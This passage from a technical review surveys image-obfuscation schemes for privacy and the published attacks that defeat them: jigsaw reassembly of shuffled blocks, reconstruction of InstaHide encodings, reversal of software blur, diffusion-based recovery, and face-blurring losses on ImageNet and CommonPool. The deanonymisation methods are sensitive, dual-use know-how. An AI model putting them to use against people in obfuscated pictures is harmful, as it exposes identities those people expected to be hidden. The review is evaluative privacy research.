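The results of matching tests also depend on the reference photos. *Forbes* (2024) asked 15 volunteers to match obfuscated faces to one of five photos, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The matching photo always had a different pose and background from the photo that had been obfuscated, so the volunteers could not just look for the same scene.

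### Vision-language models as viewers

Raynal and colleagues also sent 245 blends from each dataset to Google Vision, an image-recognition service with about 20,000 categories. They counted a picture as recognised if an original class appeared among the service's top ten labels. The best dSSIM thresholds were between 0.47 and 0.56, lower than for people, so they concluded that the human thresholds were strict enough for both people and software. But the comparison doesn't show that software recognises less than people do, because the participants had a list of ten possible answers while Google Vision had thousands of possible labels.

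Researchers could give a vision-language model, which answers written questions about a picture, the same test as the participants, including the list of answers. No published study appears to have done this with mixed or shuffled pictures. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on noise. It tested three open-source models on whether pictures were private, and the large models' answers were robust to random noise, compression and changes in lighting. Smaller networks built to classify privacy were more accurate, so general-purpose models may not be the most capable choice for a recognition test.

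*Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about original and obfuscated pictures. The answers were on average 75% similar after blurring and 74% similar after masking. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers would be for two unrelated pictures. A separate leakage score was 10% or less for 90% of the answers about blurred pictures and 86% of those about masked pictures. A mask hides everything under it, so any leaks from masked pictures probably came from the surroundings or from details that the mask missed.

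*PrivMark* (2026) combines privacy and usefulness in one score. It measures how well a method prevents models from describing a person's biometric features, and how accurately those models still answer questions about other pictures. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. For example, perfect privacy with 27% accuracy gives a score of 43%.

PrivMark changes pixels so that the model refuses to describe the person, but this doesn't necessarily hide anything from a human viewer. A rival method, ImageProtector, also made models refuse harmless questions, and their accuracy fell to between 27% and 49%. A test that counts a refusal as a failure to recognise the picture would therefore overstate how well the picture is hidden.

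## Experiments that try to recover the hidden content

People in a recognition test look at an obfuscated picture as it is, but a curious server operator can process it first. In a recovery attack, the operator tries to rebuild the original. In a discrimination attack, the operator only tries to tell which of a limited set of known options the picture shows, such as which of 40 employees. Some attackers have only the obfuscated pictures and a description of the method. Others obfuscate their own pictures and train a network on the results, or use a generative model that has learned what photographs usually look like.

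### Undoing a keyed scheme without the key

The scheme by Sirichotedumrong and colleagues leaves every pixel in place, inverts about half of the colour values and can reorder the three colours. In *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Chang and Case undid much of this without the key. Their simpler attack inverts every value above 127, so all values fall in the dark half of the range. The top row of the grid at the start (10, 20, 200, 210) would become 10, 20, 55, 45, no matter which of the four values the key had inverted. The brightness is wrong, but most edges survive and objects become recognisable. The attack fails on a purely black and white picture, which turns entirely black.

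Their better attack restores one pixel at a time. It tries all 48 variants of a pixel and keeps the one closest to a neighbour that it has already restored, which means minimising

$$\sum_{c \in \{R,G,B\}} |q_c - p_c|,$$

where $p$ is the candidate and $q$ the restored neighbour. The first pixel has no such neighbour, so the attacker can start from each of its 48 variants and look through the 48 resulting pictures. Both attacks work even if the owner changes the key for every picture.

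MaungMaung and Kiya cite the same paper for an attack on Tanaka's scheme that needs only encrypted pictures, but Chang and Case say they had no such attack. They could break the scheme only by choosing pictures and getting them encrypted. If every colour value in a 4 by 4 test picture differs from all the others and from their inverses, the encrypted version shows where each value went and whether the key inverted it. A block has 48 colour values, and the 256 possible values form 128 pairs of inverses, so one test picture is enough for the version Chang and Case analysed, which moves whole values. Tanaka's scheme moves half-values, which form only 8 such pairs, so an attacker would need more test pictures. The attacker must be able to add a picture to the collection and see its encrypted copy, which a server that only receives a hospital's pictures cannot do.

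Shuffling whole blocks defeats the simpler attack. When Chuman and Kiya tried that attack on the JPEG-compatible schemes, the restored pictures had an average SSIM of at most 0.06 with the originals. A jigsaw solver, which joins blocks whose edges match, did much better. The table gives its scores on 30 CIFAR-10 pictures, where 1 means complete reassembly.

| Scheme | 4 pieces | 16 pieces |
|---|---|---|
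| Blocks moved, rotated and inverted | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Smaller blocks shuffled too, same keys for all colours | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Smaller blocks shuffled too, separate keys for each colour | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The score's name, "largest component", suggests that it measures the share of pieces in the largest correctly joined group. A single piece is one quarter of a four-piece puzzle and one sixteenth of a 16-piece puzzle, so scores of 0.25 and 0.06 would mean the solver joined nothing correctly. The test favoured the attacker, because Chuman and Kiya encrypted each picture with 20 different keys and counted only the solver's best result.

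They also broke a scheme that moves blocks and shuffles pixels, in *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack*. This scheme, which they attribute to Qi and colleagues, moves blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffles the pixels in each 8 by 8 quarter of a block. Every quarter has the same pixel key. Two pixels on either side of the border between a left and a right quarter usually have similar values, and the key always moves them to the same two places. For each position $p$ in the left quarter and $q$ in the right one, the attacker therefore adds up the squared differences over all such pairs of quarters $i$ and colours $c$:

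$$f(p,q) = \sum_i \sum_c \big(L_i(p,c) - R_i(q,c)\big)^2.$$

The smallest totals identify positions that were neighbours before the shuffle. The same calculation for upper and lower quarters gives the other edges. The attacker then fills in the interior by similarity to the pixels already placed, and a jigsaw solver puts the blocks in order. Although the pixel key has 64! possible orders, about 10⁸⁹, the attacker compares only 4,096 pairs of positions across each kind of border.

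On 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the restored pictures had an average SSIM of 0.97 with the originals, compared with 0.35 for the jigsaw solver alone. This was probably an easy case, because Chuman and Kiya enlarged the pictures from 32 to 224 pixels wide. Each 8 by 8 quarter therefore covers little more than one original pixel, and neighbouring values are almost identical. Shuffling each window in a different order would stop the attack at any resolution, because the attack relies on windows sharing an order.

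### Finding blends that share a picture

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a stronger form of mixing. The owner blends two private pictures with several public ones, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random (the values are centred on zero, so half are negative to begin with). With $k$ pictures in each blend, the encoded picture is

$$\tilde{x} = s \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_k p_{k-2}),$$

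where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are private, the $p$'s are public, the weights $\lambda$ add up to 1, and $s$ is a fresh grid of random signs. The owner also blends the two private labels, and encodes every picture again in each epoch. With six pictures per blend, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 89.8%. On ImageNet, a version that blends four private pictures lowered it from 77.4% to 72.6%, but only when the test pictures were encoded too. On clean test pictures the same network scored 1.4%.

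Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would have to search through about 10¹⁴ combinations of public pictures, with ten million to choose from and two in each blend. They also conjectured that it would be hard even to identify which encodings came from the same private picture. As evidence, they compared the statistics of encodings of different pictures, including individual pixel values, and could not tell the distributions apart.

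They knew that mixing alone would not require such a search. Scale every picture to have an average of 0 and a length of 1, so that the product of two unrelated pictures (multiplied pixel by pixel and added up) is close to 0. If two blends both contain the picture $x$, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, then

$$\tilde{x}_1 \cdot \tilde{x}_2 \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \,(x \cdot x) = \lambda_1 \lambda_2.$$

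The attacker can test public pictures against a blend in the same way, one at a time. Testing ten million public pictures requires computing ten million products, no matter how many of those pictures the blend contains. The random signs defend against this by bringing all the products close to 0.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020), Carlini, Deng and colleagues got around the signs and reconstructed the private pictures in five steps.

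1. They took the absolute value of every pixel. A sign flip does not change it, so the flips no longer mattered.
2. They encoded pictures from standard datasets and trained a network to judge whether two encodings share a private picture. It was right for 91% of new pairs.
3. They ran the network on every pair of encodings and sorted the encodings into groups that share a picture. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, was right 96% of the time.
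4. They read the weights of the private pictures from the blended labels.
5. They searched for the private pictures that best explain all the encodings together. If the rows of $B$ are the encodings, the rows of $A$ the unknown pictures and $M$ the table of weights, this means making the remainder in $|B| = M|A| + \text{remainder}$ as small as possible. The remainder comes from the public pictures, which change from one encoding to the next and largely average out.

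Huang and colleagues published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures. Each encoding blended six pictures. The attack by Carlini and colleagues took less than an hour and produced nearly identical copies of all 100 private pictures. They could check the copies against the originals, which they had worked out separately because the software that made the challenge used a predictable random number generator.

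The attack confirms that comparing encodings in pairs is enough to separate blends, without the $N!$ comparisons that Raynal and colleagues assumed. Carlini and colleagues say similar attacks can probably defeat Raynal's scheme, though they did not try. Raynal's scheme has no sign flips and works best when the main picture is heavily weighted, so its blends should be easier to match than InstaHide's.

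A large collection may still help the owner. With 100 private pictures, two random InstaHide encodings share one about 4% of the time. With Raynal's 22,800 pictures, a blend would share an original with only about 0.02% of the blends from the next epoch. A test that is wrong 9% of the time would produce hundreds of false matches for every true one. An attacker could run all the comparisons but would need a more reliable test, which might be possible because the main picture has so much weight in each blend.

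Carlini and colleagues argue that blending in more public pictures does not protect the private one, because the public pictures together look more like plain Gaussian noise, which the fifth step handles well. Releasing only one encoding of each picture prevents the grouping, but they found another attack for that case. They tested it on blends of four pictures, three of them from a known pool of 9,900. A generative network guessed the signs, and they then searched the pool for the pictures most similar to the blend and subtracted them. They found all three in 69 of 100 cases, which left a near-perfect copy of the private picture when the signs were right. This attack requires access to the public pictures used for mixing.

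They also proved a limit on any encoding that is useful for many tasks. If networks can learn many unrelated yes-or-no properties from the same encoded pictures, an attacker can train a classifier for each property and combine the predictions into a fingerprint of each picture. Twenty independent properties, all predicted correctly, would be enough to separate about a million pictures. The proof concerns telling encodings apart, which is easier than rebuilding the originals. An encoding made for a single task can avoid this limit, for example by replacing each picture with its label, which hides everything else.

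### Training on pictures obfuscated the same way

Noise and fresh shuffles have no key, so an attacker who knows the method can obfuscate public photographs and train a network on them. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov used such examples for discrimination attacks in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*. Their networks recognised faces, objects and handwritten digits after pixelization, blurring, and encryption of the most significant numbers in a JPEG file. They stress that the attacker need not know which features have survived, because the network learns them during training. Fan's network, which identified 77.5% of 40 people after DP-Pix, worked the same way.

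These attackers need labelled examples of the options they want to distinguish, such as photographs of the 40 people, but a recovery network needs only pairs of original and obfuscated pictures. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *PixelFade*, trained such networks on surveillance pictures of pedestrians. On one dataset, Market-1501, pictures recovered from pixelization had an SSIM of 0.51 with the originals, and those recovered from blurring had an SSIM of 0.69. Without the SSIM of the obfuscated pictures before the attack, it is hard to tell how much of this similarity the networks restored. An attacker could also use the network trained on pixelized pictures to recover shuffled ones, after averaging the pixels in each window.

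PixelFade resisted the attack best, with an SSIM of 0.18 on Market-1501 and 0.05 on a second dataset, CUHK03. It replaces a picture's pixels with random noise a few at a time. Between replacements, it adjusts the picture so that a particular person-matching network still extracts almost the same features. When all the pictures were obfuscated, this network's first match was the right person 94.2% of the time on Market-1501, compared with 95.7% for plain pictures and 64.3% for pixelized ones. But the owner must already have a trained network, so PixelFade doesn't help a hospital that wants someone else to train one.

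The recovery test may also have been too weak. Zhang and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to a typical error per pixel of

$$e = \frac{255}{10^{\text{PSNR}/20}}.$$

The values for PixelFade, 10.92 and 9.04, correspond to errors of about 73 and 90 grey levels. If the pixels of a pedestrian picture have a standard deviation of 60, an attacker who ignored the obfuscated picture and submitted a plain rectangle of the original's average colour would have an error of only 60. A network that does worse than this has probably failed to train properly, and a better attack might recover some of the original picture.

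Zhang and colleagues conclude that pictures are harder to recover the more their pixels resemble random noise. This held when they varied how noisy PixelFade's output was, but it is not a reliable rule for other methods. InstaHide's encodings also look like noise, and their pixel statistics passed Huang and colleagues' tests, yet a neural network could still identify which encodings shared an original image.

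### True detail and plausible detail

A generative model can turn an obfuscated picture into a sharp one, but the detail it adds may be wrong. MaungMaung and Kiya attacked four keyed schemes with two such models. One was built on StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, and the other on a diffusion model. They encrypted 28,000 face photographs with random keys and trained the models to produce a face from each encrypted photograph. The attack didn't need the owner's key, because CLIP, a network that summarises what a picture shows, produces similar summaries for pictures encrypted with different keys.

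The JPEG-compatible scheme protected faces least. The reconstructions often had the right skin colour and gender, and showed beards and glasses. Against the scheme that inverts pixels in place, only the StyleGAN version of the attack worked well. Tanaka's scheme mostly resisted the attack, though the diffusion model recovered some features and added others that weren't in the original. Against Madono and colleagues' scheme, which has a different key for each block, the StyleGAN version produced only an average face. That test used 16 by 16 blocks, so it doesn't show how well the 4 by 4 blocks in Madono's accuracy experiments would protect a face.

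A classifier for 40 facial attributes was right 91.71% of the time on plain pictures, 76.62% on the StyleGAN reconstructions and 80.49% on the diffusion model's. These rates are less impressive than they look because many of the attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so always guessing the more common answer would score well above 50%. MaungMaung and Kiya do not report that score. They acknowledge that the attack recovers a picture's style but cannot reproduce the picture itself.

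Gaussian noise is a more natural target for diffusion models, because removing it is what they learn to do. During training, a program adds noise of known strength to photographs and the network learns to predict the noise. If the owner releases $y = x + \sigma z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the network's prediction of $z$ is $\hat{z}(y)$, the best single guess at the original is

$$\hat{x} = y - \sigma\, \hat{z}(y).$$

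A perfectly trained network outputs the average of all the pictures that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability. This average is blurred wherever the noise leaves several possibilities open. To get a sharp picture, the attacker removes the noise in many small steps, with some randomness at each. Repeating the process gives different details in the uncertain places, so comparing several results shows the attacker which parts are guesses.

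Bayes' rule separates what the released picture $r$ contributes from what the model contributes. For two possible originals $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \cdot \frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(r \mid B)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the model's general knowledge of photographs, and the second is the evidence in the released picture. After a fresh shuffle, the second factor is exactly 1 if $A$ and $B$ have the same values in every window. The model can rightly prefer a smooth cheek to a scrambled one, but whether a mole belongs on the left or the right of the window is a guess. With Gaussian noise, ignoring clipping, the second factor is

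$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert r - B \rVert^2 - \lVert r - A \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A noisy image usually gives stronger evidence for the true picture over an alternative when the two differ in more pixels, so an attacker can recover large shapes reliably, but the finest texture is still made up. One way to check a restored face is to test whether an independent recogniser identifies the person correctly. Parnami and colleagues' denoiser passed such a test on noisy faces.

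Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, provide evidence of how much a generative model adds. They studied split inference, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. The attacker has these features and a copy of the layers that produced them. A diffusion model generates a picture in small steps, and at each step the attack shifts the picture so that its features come closer to the ones the server received. They used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on all kinds of pictures, and a model trained only on bedrooms. The table gives the similarity between reconstructions and originals for 30 pictures, measured by MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several resolutions.

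| Features taken after | Stable Diffusion | Bedroom model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Layer 6 | 0.903 | 0.824 |
| Layer 9 | 0.797 | 0.538 |
| Layer 12 | 0.674 | 0.396 |

After layer 3, the features determine the picture so fully that even the bedroom model reconstructs it. After layer 12, success depends heavily on what the model was trained on, although the bedroom model may also be less capable overall. Unusual pictures would therefore be somewhat protected against a general model, until an attacker trained one on similar pictures. An attacker with a copy of the person-matching network could also try this kind of reconstruction on PixelFade, whose output preserves that network's features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy.

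Lei and colleagues did not test noised or shuffled pixels, but their method would need little change. An attacker could compare window averages instead of the network's features, and steer the diffusion model towards pictures with the same thumbnail as the shuffled one. The result would probably look convincing, but the detail within each window would be correct only where the thumbnail and the window's pixel values allow few plausible arrangements.

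### When a lost order can be inferred

Vision transformers make it possible to shuffle features instead of pixels. A transformer turns each patch of a picture into a token, a list of numbers (768 in a common version), and a classifier often doesn't need the tokens' order. A device could therefore shuffle them before sending them to the server. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) found in *Position Matters* that this seems to work against an ordinary reconstruction network. Shuffling lowered the SSIM of the network's reconstructions from 0.700 to 0.246, averaged over the layers at which the device might stop.

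To undo the shuffling, the attackers trained a small transformer on tokens from other pictures to predict each token's original position. This is possible because traces of the position embeddings remain in the tokens even in deep layers. The attackers then reordered the tokens and ran the same reconstruction network, which worked about as well as if the device had never shuffled them.

Lei and colleagues had less success with the final layer of a different transformer. Their predictor put 21.40% of tokens in the right place, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 196 positions. Its average error was 2.34 patches. The reconstructions were worse, though some still showed key features of the original. Their predictor examined each token separately, whereas Leggio and colleagues' examined all of them together. When Leggio and colleagues compared predictors, a simple linear one also became much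 less accurate in deep layers, while the transformer predictor did not.

Leggio and colleagues then removed the position embeddings and retrained the device's layers to work without them. For an image-classification transformer, this kept the SSIM of the reconstructions below 0.4. When the device stopped after layer 8, SSIM was 0.355 and classification accuracy was 81.3%. Also training the layers to mislead a position predictor lowered SSIM to 0.211 and accuracy to 68.4%.

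A pixel carries much less information about its original position than a token does. A token describes a patch of 256 pixels and contains traces of its position, while a pixel has only three colour values and no position embedding. An attacker can infer the original order of shuffled pieces if they carry such traces, if their edges match, or if many windows share one permutation. None of these conditions holds for single pixels after a fresh shuffle, so the attacker has to rely on what photographs usually look like.

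None of the groups behind these attacks tested VisualMixer or CSVAR. CSVAR moves intact blocks, so a jigsaw solver might work on it. It also shuffles the colour channels separately, and separate colour keys defeated the solver in Chuman and Kiya's test. But their scheme also rotated and inverted the pieces, which CSVAR does not, so it is unclear whether CSVAR would defeat a solver too. VisualMixer shuffles single pixels afresh in every window, which rules out attacks that rely on edges or a shared key. An attacker would still have the thumbnail, the list of values in each window and a generative model. How much these reveal depends mostly on the window sizes.

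## Hiding only faces and number plates in large released datasets

Publishers of street scenes and general photo collections usually obfuscate only the faces and number plates that a detector finds. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, name Google Street View as an early example, along with nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. Anyone can download these pictures, so the risk is not limited to a single curious server as it was for the hospital, and the people in them may not know it.

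### Face-blurred ImageNet

Only three of the 1,000 ImageNet classes describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). Yang and colleagues nevertheless found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the dataset's 1.4 million pictures. Amazon's face detector drew boxes around the faces, and paid workers corrected them. In 20 classes chosen because they were hard for the detector, it missed an average of 2.15 faces per 50 pictures, which the workers reduced to 0.95.

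Yang and colleagues trained 15 networks on plain pictures, pictures with blurred faces and pictures with a grey rectangle over each face, and tested each network on the kind of picture it was trained on. Average top-1 accuracy was 70.0% with plain pictures, 69.4% with blurred faces and 69.1% with covered faces. The loss was larger in classes where faces fill more of the picture. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.30 points in classes where the blur covered less than 1% of the area, and by 4.04 points where it covered at least 8%. The harmonica and mask classes lost almost 9 points, because people hold or wear these objects in front of their faces.

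Results for single classes can mislead. Top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, even though few pictures of either breed contain a human face. The two breeds look so similar that the networks label a picture as one or the other almost arbitrarily.

Networks trained on face-blurred ImageNet were also about as good a starting point for other tasks, such as recognising scenes or detecting objects, as networks trained on the original images. This was broadly true even for recognising smiles and glasses, although for that task the networks received further training on clear faces.

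### Reversing a blur

Mahloujifar and colleagues at Meta tested whether such a blur hides what is under it. Blurring spreads information out without removing much of it. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have values of 10 and 30, and a blur gives each pixel three quarters of its own value plus one quarter of its neighbour's, the blurred values are 15 and 25. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the 10 and 30 by solving two equations with two unknowns.

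The attack solves the same problem for a whole picture. If $y$ is the published picture and $G$ the obfuscation, it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert y - G(x) \rVert.$$

The program starts with random noise as its guess, blurs the guess exactly as the publisher's software would, and compares the result with the published picture. It then adjusts every pixel of the guess to reduce the difference, and repeats this 5,000 times.

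Shortcuts in real blurring software make this harder. PIL, a widely used image library, makes three passes along the rows and three along the columns, and rounds the values after each pass. Rounding hides small changes, so the attack can't calculate which way to shift a pixel. Mahloujifar and colleagues rebuilt the software step by step and calculated the direction as if rounding let every change through. They also make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the blur settings and the exact region. However, some publishers release their code, and the attack covers the published procedure for face-blurred ImageNet.

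Pixelization defeats this attack because it leaves too many solutions. It would turn the two pixels into 20 and 20, and any pair that adds up to 40 fits equally well. The pixelized picture is also a perfect solution, since pixelizing it again changes nothing. The attack uses no information about what faces or digits look like, though this could help it choose among the solutions. Trained recovery networks and diffusion models do use such information, but Mahloujifar and colleagues tried neither.

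### Reading digits and number plates

To avoid identifying real people, Mahloujifar and colleagues measured privacy on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from Street View (SVHN) and number plates. They describe pixelization by the number of blocks, whereas Fan gives the size of each block in pixels. Their 4 by 4 pixelization divides the whole region into 16 blocks, so each block of a 100 by 100 pixel face measures 25 by 25 pixels.

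The table shows how often a network classified the digit correctly. The "published" and "reversed" results are for a network trained on clear digits, which correctly classified 94.49% of clear house numbers and 98.8% of clear MNIST digits. The "trained" results are for the discrimination attack, in which the network learned from labelled digits with the same obfuscation. The small blur has the same relative strength as the one in face-blurred ImageNet.

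| Obfuscation | House numbers, published | Reversed | Trained | MNIST, published | Reversed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blur | 56.77% | 84.22% | 84% | 47.8% | 79.82% | 97.58% |
| Large blur | 29.57% | 55.41% | 72% | 12.94% | 58.82% | 95.75% |
| Pixelization, 4 by 4 | 25.87% | 25.88% | 55.07% | 23.5% | 23.43% | 83.54% |
| Pixelization, 2 by 2 | 19.58% | 19.59% | 23.82% | 14.7% | 14.71% | 51.16% |
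| Pixelization, 1 by 1 | 19.55% | 19.56% | 19.58% | 5.61% | 5.58% | 22.06% |
| DP-Pix, 4 by 4 | 21.14% | 25.94% | 49.23% | 28.3% | 23.84% | 80.87% |

Reversal made most of the blurred house numbers readable but had no effect on the pixelized numbers. The scores near 19.6% mean that nothing was legible, because about that share of the test digits are 1s, and a program that always answered "1" would score about the same.

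Reversing the smaller blur on number plates raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88%. Reversing 4 by 4 pixelization left the share at 24.6%. Even when a plate was reduced to a single flat colour, 22% of characters were read correctly, perhaps because the reading program had learned the fixed layout of European plates.

Pixelization gave much less protection against the trained network, which identified 83.54% of MNIST digits and 55.07% of house numbers. Even when each MNIST digit was reduced to one flat colour, the network identified 22.06%, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common digit. The average brightness shows how much ink a digit contains, and a 1 contains little. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider this attack less realistic because the attacker needs labelled examples with the same obfuscation, though anyone who knows the method can make them.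 The researchers had too few labelled characters to try the attack on number plates, so the results don't show that 4 by 4 pixelization protects a plate against a trained network.

They give the strength of the noise in their version of DP-Pix as 0.04 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is a σ of about 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The noise lowered the trained network's accuracy by 2.7 points on MNIST and 5.8 on house numbers. For two grey faces whose 16 block averages all differ by 20, noise of this strength gives an ε of about 68 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so it offers no useful differential privacy. The reversal results for DP-Pix are weak evidence, since the attack assumes that the obfuscation isn't random.

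### How much accuracy the networks lost

Mahloujifar and colleagues then obfuscated the faces in several training collections. One contained the 2.1 billion picture-caption pairs used to train MetaCLIP, a model that learns which captions belong to which pictures. It can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on the classes, by choosing the class name that fits best. Its test pictures were not obfuscated. The other tasks were ordinary ImageNet classification, outlining objects, and dense pose estimation, which matches each pixel of a person to a point on the body. The last two columns give average precision out of 100.

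| Faces | ImageNet, top-1 | MetaCLIP, ImageNet | MetaCLIP, traffic signs | Outlining objects | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.85% | 64.83% | 35.52% | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Blurred | 74.98% | 64.35% | 38.98% | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Pixelized, 1 by 1 | 75.36% | 64.83% | 35.50% | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix, 4 by 4 | 75.33% | 64.67% | 37.30% | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black rectangle | 75.09% | 64.38% | 32.94% | 34.4 | 61.0 |

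These losses are small because the network used little information from the faces. The best evidence is the black rectangle, which removes everything inside the face box but lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.76 points. An owner who has to hide whole pictures can't expect losses this small.

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that blurring preserves the most utility and the black rectangle the least, with pixelization and DP-Pix in between. The pose results fit that order, but blurring had the lowest top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. On traffic signs, where faces should hardly matter, the scores ranged from 2.6 points below the plain result to 3.5 above it. Random variation between training runs probably explains much of that spread, and could also explain gaps of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet.

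These training tests used 1 by 1 pixelization, which replaces each face with a flat rectangle in its average colour. They did not include training on 4 by 4 pixelization without noise.

### Tasks that involve people

*Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) found a much larger loss when people were the subject. The study altered only the training pictures and tested on unaltered ones. In two collections of driving scenes, obscuring faces made no significant difference, since most people were small and many faced away from the camera. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, average precision for locating joints and facial points fell from 65.2 to 53.5 with blurred faces and to 52.0 with grey rectangles.

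The network became worse at finding people, not just their eyes and noses. Hukkelås and Lindseth suggest that it learned to recognise people partly by the blur, which the original photographs lack. When they replaced each face with a generated one instead of blurring it, the score fell only to 60.6.

Mahloujifar and colleagues measured a loss of only about 2 points in pose estimation on COCO pictures. The tasks differ, and the researchers do not say whether they obfuscated the faces in their pose test. If they did, the network could have used the blur as a cue in the test as well. The 2-point figure is therefore not a reliable guide for a publisher whose users will run their models on ordinary photographs.

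People can also be identified by things other than their faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, an audit discussed below, found names in captions, and clothing or build can be enough for a recognition program. In *Realistic Full-Body Anonymization with Surface-Guided GANs* (2022), a network still matched 82.1% of pedestrians to the right person after their faces had been changed. Hiding the whole body protects people better but reduces accuracy far more. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's tests on Cityscapes, one of the two driving collections, average precision for people fell from 35.0 to 2.1 with blurred bodies and to 20.3 with generated ones. When they left people out of the task, hiding bodies did not worsen recognition of cars, buses and trucks.

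Better generators may remove much of this loss. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a detector trained on people generated by a diffusion model detected real people just as well as one trained on the original pictures. In the same test, precision fell with the older generator that Hukkelås and Lindseth used.

Models that generate pictures also need realistic faces in their training data. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) describes a model that turns a map of labelled regions into a photograph. After training on blurred faces, the model scored lower on how well its pictures matched the maps, by 5.0 points on a version of COCO but only 0.4 on Cityscapes. The scores for unblurred faces came from another group's published results, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

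### Faces that the detector misses

Mahloujifar and colleagues assume a good detector, but a face that the detector misses stays sharp. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a release of 12.8 billion links to pictures on the web with their captions. The download program blurs faces by default. In a test on 3,293 pictures, its detector found every clearly visible face in 90.53% of the pictures that had at least one. Blurring lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 28.7% to 28.2% for one selection of the pictures and from 20.9% to 19.6% for another.

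At this scale, even a small miss rate leaves many people exposed. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that at least 100 million pictures in CommonPool show real faces without a box. They also examined 139 pictures with faces where the accompanying text gave the person's full name and their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Only 119 of these had boxes, and the text still named the people whose faces were blurred.

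CommonPool users can also switch off the blurring, because it happens on their own machines. The published face coordinates then make the faces easy to collect. A publisher who distributes only obfuscated pictures avoids this problem, but the detector can still miss faces.

### Different block sizes for people and background

Obfuscating the background as well gives some protection to people the detector misses. Liu (2025), in *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization*, applies DP-Pix to the whole picture, with small blocks on people and large ones elsewhere. A segmentation program can identify which blocks belong to a person. At an earlier stage of the work, DP-Pix with equal-sized blocks took about 2 milliseconds per high-definition frame on a graphics processor.

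Small blocks preserve more of a person's outline but need more noise for the same ε. In Liu's main example, m is 32 and ε is 0.5. The noise scales for background blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and body blocks of 4 by 4 pixels are

$$\frac{255 \cdot 32}{32^2 \cdot 0.5} \approx 16 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{255 \cdot 32}{4^2 \cdot 0.5} = 1{,}020.$$

After clipping, about 88% of the blocks covering a person of medium brightness would be pure black or pure white, so the person would look like static against a coarse background.

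Liu reports that a program for cutting out people still found their outlines almost perfectly. The overlap with the true outlines (intersection over union) was 0.949, compared with 0.957 on the original pictures. But Liu had used the true outlines to decide where to put the small blocks, so the static marked the shape the program had to find. With blocks of the same size everywhere, the overlap was close to 0. The result shows that the method can preserve a silhouette, but not that a network could learn anything else about the person.

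The privacy proof also treats the division into people and background as fixed. But the division depends on the picture, and changing 32 pixels might change which blocks the program assigns to a person, so the stated ε does not cover what the division reveals. Liu acknowledges that body contours may still allow recognition.

In a separate test with 100 celebrities, a face recogniser identified the person correctly in 89% of plain grey pictures and in 1% to 57% of obfuscated ones, depending on the settings. Liu used m = 1 here, which protects a single pixel, because stronger noise would have pushed every result towards the 1% expected from guessing. With 4 by 4 blocks and ε = 5, the noise scale was only about 3 grey levels, and the recogniser was right 43% of the time. The recogniser had not been trained on obfuscated faces, so an attacker who trained one on them would probably do better.
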